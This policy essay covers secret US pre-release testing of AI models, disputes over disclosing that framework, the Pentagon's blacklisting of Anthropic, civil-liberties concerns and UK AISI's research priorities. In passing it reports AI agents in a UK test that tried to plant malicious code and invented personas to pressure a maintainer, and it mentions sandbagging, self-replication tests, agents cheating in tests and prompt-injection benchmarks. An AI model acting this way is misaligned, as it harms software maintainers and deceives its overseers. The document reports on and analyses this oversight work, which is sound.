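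Budd made a modest request, asking the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". The headline of the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) was blunter. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks after the letter. There is no evidence that the letter caused this, but Budd's examples were all about Chinese models, so CAISI's later reports gave him a good part of what he had asked for.

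### The framework that the White House withheld

The White House has been more open about wanting to keep the August framework private. The June order required classified tests but not a classified framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official as saying on 3 August that the documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials briefed companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details.

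Some of the terms leaked anyway. Sources told Axios that a covered model had to be state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies should submit models as close to launch as possible, and that a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. If that is right, the NSA may have less control than the order suggests. Small developers who were not in the briefings have little besides such leaks to plan with.

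The Center for American Progress reported that several senators had written to the administration asking for information about the framework. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench them. The groups also thought Congress should see the framework before writing its own AI laws.

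Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested records on 7 August from the offices of the cyber director and science adviser, the Treasury, and Commerce's export-control bureau, then sued all four on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the legal authority and the criteria for early access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The science adviser's office soon released 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, despite an agreement that month, the administration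 declined to produce the key documents.

The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter from the cyber director's office on behalf of all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
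- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. The government identified this as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that named the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model.

These descriptions show that the messages began the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and more than a month before the framework was finished. They suggest that officials have treated at least one model as covered, and that the cyber director's office, which received the companies' customer lists, is central to the process for clearing partners.

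The legal grounds for withholding the messages look stronger than those for withholding the framework. Companies' customer lists are confidential commercial information, which the Freedom of Information Act protects. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. An agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs it. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the test for "secret" nor the one for "top secret", though the wording may be careless.

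The government also cited the exemption for presidential communications and internal advice. That exemption normally protects the discussion that leads to a policy better than it protects a finished policy that officials apply to outsiders. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers. The AI framework has circulated even more widely, since companies have seen it. A third ground, a 2015 law on cybersecurity information that companies share with the government, seems an odd fit for rules the government wrote. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

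### Which parts need to be secret?

The first argument for secret testing is that published results could help attackers. A criminal who read a full account of a model's hacking skills would learn which model to use, which flaws it can exploit and which requests get past its safeguards. If the model has open weights, its developer can't withdraw it after the account appears. The NSA's tests may also reflect what it has learned about foreign hackers' methods, so publishing a test could show those hackers how closely the agency has been watching them.

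Publishing the questions can also ruin a test. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data even if nobody intends to cheat. The model can then score well by remembering the answer. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why this worries testers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 41.7%, 36 points behind. PortBench tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another language, so familiarity with the public problems may explain only part of the difference. Still, a government that relied on the public test alone would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

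Secrecy also helps testers get access to unreleased models. Developers share these with CAISI voluntarily, and a company that expects an embarrassing report may withhold its next model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a related argument that adversaries would learn from published criteria what officials check for.

These are strong reasons to keep the exact questions and attack methods secret, perhaps for years, but a tester can still describe a test in general terms. For example, CAISI's private HijackEval measures whether an attacker can take over an AI agent by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI publishes that description and the scores without revealing the attacks it uses.

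The threshold is a harder case. Publishing the exact figure could show a foreign service which attacks worry the NSA most, and could let developers keep their models just below it. Even a list of covered models might reveal roughly where the threshold is. If the NSA announced that Mythos Preview was covered and GPT-5.5 was not, anyone with CAISI's table could guess that the threshold corresponded to a score between 41% and 57% on ExploitBench. The guess would be rough because the NSA uses a different test, and it would help developers more than hackers. The NSA could still describe in general terms the abilities that concern it.

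For test results, the timing of publication matters most. A report that a model can break into hospital software should wait until engineers have fixed the software, and perhaps until the developer has improved the model's safeguards. After that, attackers would learn little from an overall score that they could not learn by using the model. Developers often publish such scores themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench and another hacking test before it released the model's weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

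The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of the process. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object to it. Spies would like to know which companies have early access to a powerful model, which would justify withholding the names of trusted partners, but not the criteria for choosing them. The White House has withheld both the rules and the names.

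Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders spotted the likely trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the design. If the NSA's hacking test has a serious flaw, only people with clearances can notice it, and most of them work for the government or its contractors. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invited "corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence of either in the framework, but if a company were being favoured, its rivals would struggle to prove it.

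### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI works closely with part of GCHQ, and has been much more open about American models than CAISI has. The best example is its disclosure of the failed test in July 2026. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on 28 July, using several models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Some agents tried to plant malicious code in a software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

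A week later the institute published an account that named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute said it had changed its testing procedures because of the incident. The account embarrassed UK AISI as well as the two companies. An institute that mainly wanted to protect its reputation or its access to models would have waited longer or said less.

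On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It cautioned against reading too much into this, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models extra access at the start. A company that runs a similar network can use this information to judge how urgently it needs to improve its defences. The NSA may have found the same thing, but it has not told the public.

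Because both institutes publish, outsiders can sometimes compare their work. In July UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. Using different tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment even though the US government had reportedly restricted CAISI's reports the month before. CAISI also relies on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, which it used to run ExploitBench.

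UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 advanced systems, but its charts use only a representative selection of the institute's tasks. The July report also mentions internal evaluations from 2025 that found open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. UK AISI therefore withholds much of its test material and chooses which results to release, so outsiders can't tell how many unflattering ones it has left out.

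British information law would allow UK AISI to be far more secretive than it is. Suppose a journalist asks for the results of a test that the institute ran with the NCSC. GCHQ's exemption would let the ministry withhold anything that came from the NCSC. The ministry might also withhold the institute's own results on grounds of national security or commercial harm, though it would first have to weigh the public interest. The journalist could then appeal to the Information Commissioner and after that to a tribunal. A request like this could easily take more than a year, by which time the model would be obsolete. The public knows about the July incident because UK AISI chose to publish it.

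### Who caused the secrecy?

A testing institute can be close to an intelligence service and still publish its findings. UK AISI is closer to one than CAISI is, but it has published an account of its own failure and detailed results for OpenAI's latest models, and CAISI has published nothing comparable.

In the United States, the known decisions came from the White House. Trump ordered the classified tests, Cairncross reportedly restricted CAISI, and Cairncross's office refused to release the framework. There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for any of this, though it may have given advice in private, and the secrecy suits an agency that prefers to work unobserved. CAISI had published a few of its evaluations, but the NSA can refuse to release even unclassified details of its activities. Trump therefore made it very unlikely that the public would see the results when he gave the NSA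 the test that determines which models are covered.

Publishing also carries different risks for the two governments. A finding by UK AISI has no legal effect, so ministers can let the institute publish it without having to defend a decision. An American finding may help determine who gets a model early or whether Commerce restricts it, and publishing it would give companies something to challenge. Officials therefore have a motive to keep the results secret, even though the public has more reason to want them when they can affect government decisions.

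The UK could also become less open about AI models. A future technology secretary could stop UK AISI from publishing without changing the law, much as a minister reportedly ended publication of the annual reports on Huawei.

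## What happens to civil liberties?

The documented harm to civil liberties has so far come mainly from the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, which acted openly against one company. The NSA's secret tests have raised fears but produced no proven abuse. Executive Order 14409 does little to calm those fears. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order never mentions privacy or civil liberties, even though it offers an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people.

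### Privacy

Access to a model does not automatically give an agency access to the conversations people have with it. The developer keeps those conversations in its own records, and a copy of the model in a government laboratory does not include them. If the NSA tested Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, it could ask its own questions and study the answers, but it could not look up what a nurse in Ohio asked Heron about her divorce last week.

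The separation isn't perfect. Models memorise some of their training text, and researchers have got them to repeat real people's names and phone numbers. If the developer had trained Heron on customers' chats, the model might repeat fragments of those too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies in the programme may face probing questions about their training data. A company that answered by handing over samples could reveal far more than the model would. The White House order calls for confidentiality and limits on use but does not mention the developer's customers.

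A model mainly gives the NSA a better way to analyse data it already has. In a letter published in January 2024, the agency's director confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet connections from commercial sellers, without a warrant. Analysts can study only a small share of such records closely, but a model could write a profile of everyone in them. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, raises the issue of using general-purpose models to compile all possible information on citizens.

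American law treats the model and the data very differently.

| What an agency wants | Main rules | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|
| A model to test or use | Its agreement with the developer | None |
| An American's chats, for intelligence | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Court order, based on evidence that the person is an agent of a foreign power |
| The chats of a foreigner abroad | Section 702 of FISA | A court approves the general procedures, not each target |
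| A suspect's chats, for a criminal case | Stored Communications Act | Usually a warrant |
| Data on sale to anyone, to feed into a model | Executive Order 12333 and internal rules | None |

No surveillance law governs the first row, so the NSA could obtain Heron without asking a judge. Whether it then used Heron lawfully would depend on the data its staff entered. An AI company that stores customers' chats probably must comply with section 702, because Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024.

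According to Defense One, the NSA's Tim Kosiba promised human checks for compliance with surveillance laws and the agency's internal rules. These checks should catch improper searches by a model. They are less useful against profiling based on purchased data, because people can't triple-check a million profiles and the profiling may not break any rules.

A contract can forbid what the law allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the best-documented example, Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. The policy allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits because it could not see what the agencies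 typed or read the risk scores its monitoring tool recorded. Defense One reports that the NSA has "carveouts" with Anthropic but does not give their terms, so it is unclear whether the surveillance limit covers the agency's use of Mythos.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated that change. The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

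Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", in remarks quoted by WFMD. But the government can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans, and a model could turn that data into something most people would call mass surveillance. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance could therefore rule out some legal uses. The Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier deciding what the military may do. That objection has merit, because voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a president.

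On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

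Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She struck down one designation, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government stopped relying on the argument about disabling or altering Claude. Lin noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about the contract the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

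On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. It reasoned that although Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model, the company shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use old versions for ever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

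Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as targeting deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts judged different actions. The Pentagon may reasonably refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But that does not explain why Hegseth ordered contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to do so. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for that order.

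The remaining designation is still in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

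### Leverage over releases

Neither lawsuit concerned the release of a model, but the Pentagon is involved in both the lawsuits and the model tests. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the June order directs the defence secretary to design the tests "through the Director of NSA". The official who decides which models are covered therefore works for the secretary who blacklisted Anthropic.

A developer could be negotiating surveillance terms with one part of the Pentagon while another part tests its next model. Losing military contracts would hurt, but a delayed release would affect all its customers. The developer might give way on surveillance without being threatened. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the contract and the test results would both be secret.

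There is no public evidence that this has happened, though the Brennan Center reported suspicions about the June export-control order. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July and was still fighting the Pentagon in October, so it does not seem to have given up its limits in exchange. The NSA also kept using Anthropic's models, which suggests that the agency did not share Hegseth's view of the company, or at least found the models too useful to lose.

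### Due process

Due process normally requires the government to tell people its case against them, and let them respond, before it takes away something they have a right to. The June order guarantees neither reasons nor a hearing, so Heron's developer would have to rely on more general laws, which fit its situation poorly.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but generally only if those decisions are final and have legal consequences. The government would argue that the NSA's label has no legal consequences because it imposes no duty. On a similar question, Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as a final decision because it told contractors to obey at once and he had the power to punish those who didn't. Heron's developer could argue the same about the label if officials or contractors began to act on it, but its case would be weak until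 then.

A company can also make a constitutional claim. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, it can claim due process if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right. Lin relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must therefore warn such a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Heron's developer would find it harder to show either kind of harm. An official finding that its model is very good at hacking would do little damage to its reputation and might even attract customers. The developer would have a much better claim if the Commerce Department then banned exports of Heron because of the label.

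Courts have the least power to review export controls, which the government used in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company challenging one has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. The Cato Institute (2026) says that the government justified the June controls with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that the model was safe.

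Even a developer that won the right to an explanation might learn very little. Courts have required the government to disclose unclassified evidence to the company, but have let it show classified evidence only to the judge. Heron's threshold is classified, and its test results may be too, so the government could withhold most of the explanation from its developer.

A hearing is useful as well as fair. The Pentagon's main fear about Claude rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked. An NSA tester could make a similar mistake, for example by testing a version of Heron that the developer had already decided not to release. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that under older export rules, the government kept its assessment methods secret but published the thresholds, such as encryption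 key length. A company could therefore work out whether the rules applied to its product.

The D.C. Circuit has made it easier for the government to delay a hearing until after it has acted. The majority held that the Pentagon could notify Anthropic after excluding it, because the department needed to act quickly. It also found that skipping the earlier notice required by the 2018 law had done no harm, since Anthropic later made its case and lost. The court expedited the case but still took 200 days to decide it, more than ten times as long as the June shutdown lasted.

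### Foreign users and staff

The June order against Anthropic applied to "any foreign national", so it covered a Canadian radiologist at a Toronto hospital and, read literally, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Those rules normally exempt permanent residents and refugees, but the wording of the June order seems broader.

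The effect on users is well documented, since the shutdown reached Americans too. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on products that the government can switch off without published criteria. The effect on Anthropic's foreign employees is less clear, including whether any had to stop work on the models during the 19 days.

Foreign users have few ways to object. Non-citizens inside the United States have a constitutional right to due process, but those abroad generally do not, so the radiologist in Toronto would have had almost no case. Non-citizens working in the country can also lose protection. Employment law normally stops a company from turning away permanent residents and refugees because they are not citizens, but allows it when a law or government order requires it. The clearance rule that the NSA reportedly drafted for cryptography research would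 affect foreign staff for longer than the June order did.

### Speech

Critics also fear that officials who can delay a model's release will begin to judge the views in its answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, imagines a reviewer telling a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". No public evidence shows that American officials have made a model's release depend on such views. But in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", and gave diversity policies as an example of the bias to avoid. A government may set that condition for its own purchases, but applying it to models for the public would be censorship.

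Rules that require official permission before publication are especially hard to justify under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later sued NIST, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code could be speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

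A model is harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program was, because nobody can read its weights to learn what someone thinks. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers can reply that they express something when they train a model to answer one way rather than another. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about social media companies that choose which posts to show.

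The NSA's hacking test would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if models are speech. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A test of whether Heron can break into a hospital's computers similarly targets what the model can do. Courts would almost certainly reject a demand that Heron praise the president's trade policy, because that would target its message.

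A scheme that is called voluntary can still face this kind of challenge. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that it was practising censorship. The same reasoning would apply to an official who hinted that a model might get through review faster if it gave different answers. However, the developer would have to prove that the official had said so and be willing to sue a government that was still reviewing its products.

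Anthropic has been willing to sue and has had unusually broad support. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) was also on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists other supporters in the Washington case, including 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Some people at Anthropic's main rivals evidently thought the government could do the same to their employers.

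### China's content tests

In China, a single review covers both security and political content. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, ranging from subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

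A separate part of the exam tests which questions the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, because the chatbot must also give approved answers to some of them.

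China's chatbot tests show how easily officials can add political questions to a test that a product must pass before release. They are weaker evidence that security testing leads to censorship, since China had censored the internet for decades before it had chatbots to test. The American order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so officials who wanted to test a model's politics would have to go beyond it.

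### Statutes, inspectors and what they can catch

Defenders of the NSA's role point out that the agency is under far more legal supervision than most of the government. It needs a court order to target an American's communications. An inspector general investigates its conduct, and committees in both houses of Congress can demand secret documents. These overseers can see the classified tests that the public can't. The FISA court has also repeatedly found violations and made agencies change their procedures.

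The US system of intelligence oversight allowed the NSA to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in secret for years. Judges on the FISA court had approved the programme, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 made an effective public challenge possible, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the collection. Some of this oversight has since weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and several other inspectors general. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions.

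No public evidence shows that the NSA or any other agency has used the testing of AI models for domestic surveillance. The reported uses of Mythos involve American military networks and those of foreign rivals. The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, because current and former officials have talked to reporters about the NSA's use of the model and none is known to have described spying on Americans. But a developer would be unlikely to discover such surveillance, since it can't see what the agency types into a model running on the government's own systems.

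## Which AI risks get attention, and which lose it?

AI can harm people in ways unrelated to spying, such as by giving a poor teenager different career advice from a rich one. Britain's AI institute used to test for this. Critics say that when governments turn to security agencies, they neglect such harms and treat "safety" as protection from enemies and criminals. The critics are right that Britain has neglected bias, but wrong about most other subjects. Their claim fits the United States better, although politicians made the known decisions in both countries.

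### What Britain dropped

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the new body to test:

- Abilities that could help someone do harm, such as hacking, making weapons or spreading disinformation.
- Effects on society, including biased answers, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy.
- The strength of a model's safeguards.
- Loss of control, for example when an AI system deceives its overseers or makes copies of itself.

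Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The UK AI Safety Institute did test for bias. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model gave career advice, as a friend might, to invented teenagers with various hobbies and personalities. Researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly affect what someone earns, and they varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers if the parents were affluent, but in only 13% if they were less affluent. The share of answers that suggested becoming a historian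 rose from 4% with affluent parents to 74% with less affluent ones. This was one example, so it does not show how often such large differences occur.

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the renamed body would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

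Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He argued that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also thought the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias.

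Politics probably mattered too. Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with the Trump administration's. Freedom of speech was not among the institute's four original subjects, so Kyle was ruling out work it had never planned. He may have been reassuring Washington, where many Republicans associated AI safety with censorship.

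Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit removal of bias. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle, and warned that neglecting them could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government ignored questions such as which data AI models are trained on, the largest internet platforms would decide the answers.

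The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, likewise told parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's official remit contradicts this, because it included effects on society alongside hacking and weapons. The claim fits the institute's published tests better. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, nine months before the name change, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards, but not bias.

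### What Britain kept

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six risks. Three are the misuse of AI for hacking, dangerous science and crime. The others are autonomous systems that escape human control, AI's influence on people's opinions and feelings, and the effects of AI's spread through society. The last of these was new that year. The list does not include bias. The institute planned to study whether AI advice about careers, health or relationships helps or harms people, but not whether that advice differs according to their parents' jobs.

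The UK AI Security Institute's work on loss of control grew. Its agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and includes plans to study models that deliberately do badly in tests to hide their abilities. The institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* warns that no known technical fix would stay reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. By February 2026, a programme led by the institute had raised £27 million and chosen 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

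AISI's blog gives a rough measure of the change. It lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the institute changed its name, and 72 from then until late October 2026. Of the later posts, about 18 concern models that might deceive people, break rules or escape control, and about nine concern hacking. Another eight or so examine effects on people and society, including whether chatbots mislead voters and why they flatter their users. None of the later posts mentions bias in its title or summary. The blog is an imperfect guide to how staff spend their time, especially since the institute keeps much of its work on weapons secret. Still, the research on flattery suggests that the institute is not concerned only with enemies and criminals.

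### Did anyone else take over bias?

Kyle named two replacements, but neither does the same job. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for companies with ideas for reducing bias, had opened in October 2023, so it was not created to take over the institute's work. Its whole fund, up to £400,000 of public money, was less than 1% of what the institute now gets in a year. The other, the department's work on "AI assurance", encourages companies to check their own systems.

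British regulators can still act when a biased product harms someone. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited AI recruitment tools in 2024 and found that some let employers filter out candidates by characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Birtwistle had this kind of harm in mind when he pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In Australia, the government demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it, using a crude automated calculation that an institute testing the most advanced models would probably have missed.

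The gap is in testing general-purpose models before release. If a new chatbot steers poorer teenagers away from well-paid careers, no British regulator is likely to notice until many people have used it. Users who see only their own advice can't tell that someone else got better advice.

### How the American remit narrowed

The first American institute also had broad aims. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarises them as covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had singled out models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that might evade human control through deception. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

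The institute itself survived, narrowly avoiding major cuts by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. Lutnick was promising companies less interference, which fits poorly with the idea that security agencies were taking over. MacKenzie was pleased that the "core mission" had continued, writing in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

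That mission has narrowed. The current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention individual rights or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" may discourage work on dangers that no one has yet seen, though it needn't exclude misbehaviour that testers can observe. The centre has written about AI agents that cheat in tests, and NIST has published its advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

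The centre still examines models for slanted answers when a rival state might be behind them. Its remit includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' models, and in 2025 it measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It has no comparable test for whether models give Americans worse advice because of their race. This contrast is the best evidence in either country for the critics' claim.

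No other federal body is known to have taken over testing frontier models for discrimination. Civil rights law still covers a bank that uses a biased model to refuse loans. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is how a biased model usually discriminates.

Executive Order 14409 is even narrower, because the White House asked only for tests of hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISSI might still test it under a voluntary agreement, and the White House Accord requires the model's developer to monitor biological risks.

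| Document | Hacking | Chemical or biological weapons | Loss of control | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's founding paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI's research agenda, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISSI's remit, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Foreign influence only |
| Order 14409's benchmarks, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

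### Why open-weight models are outside the framework

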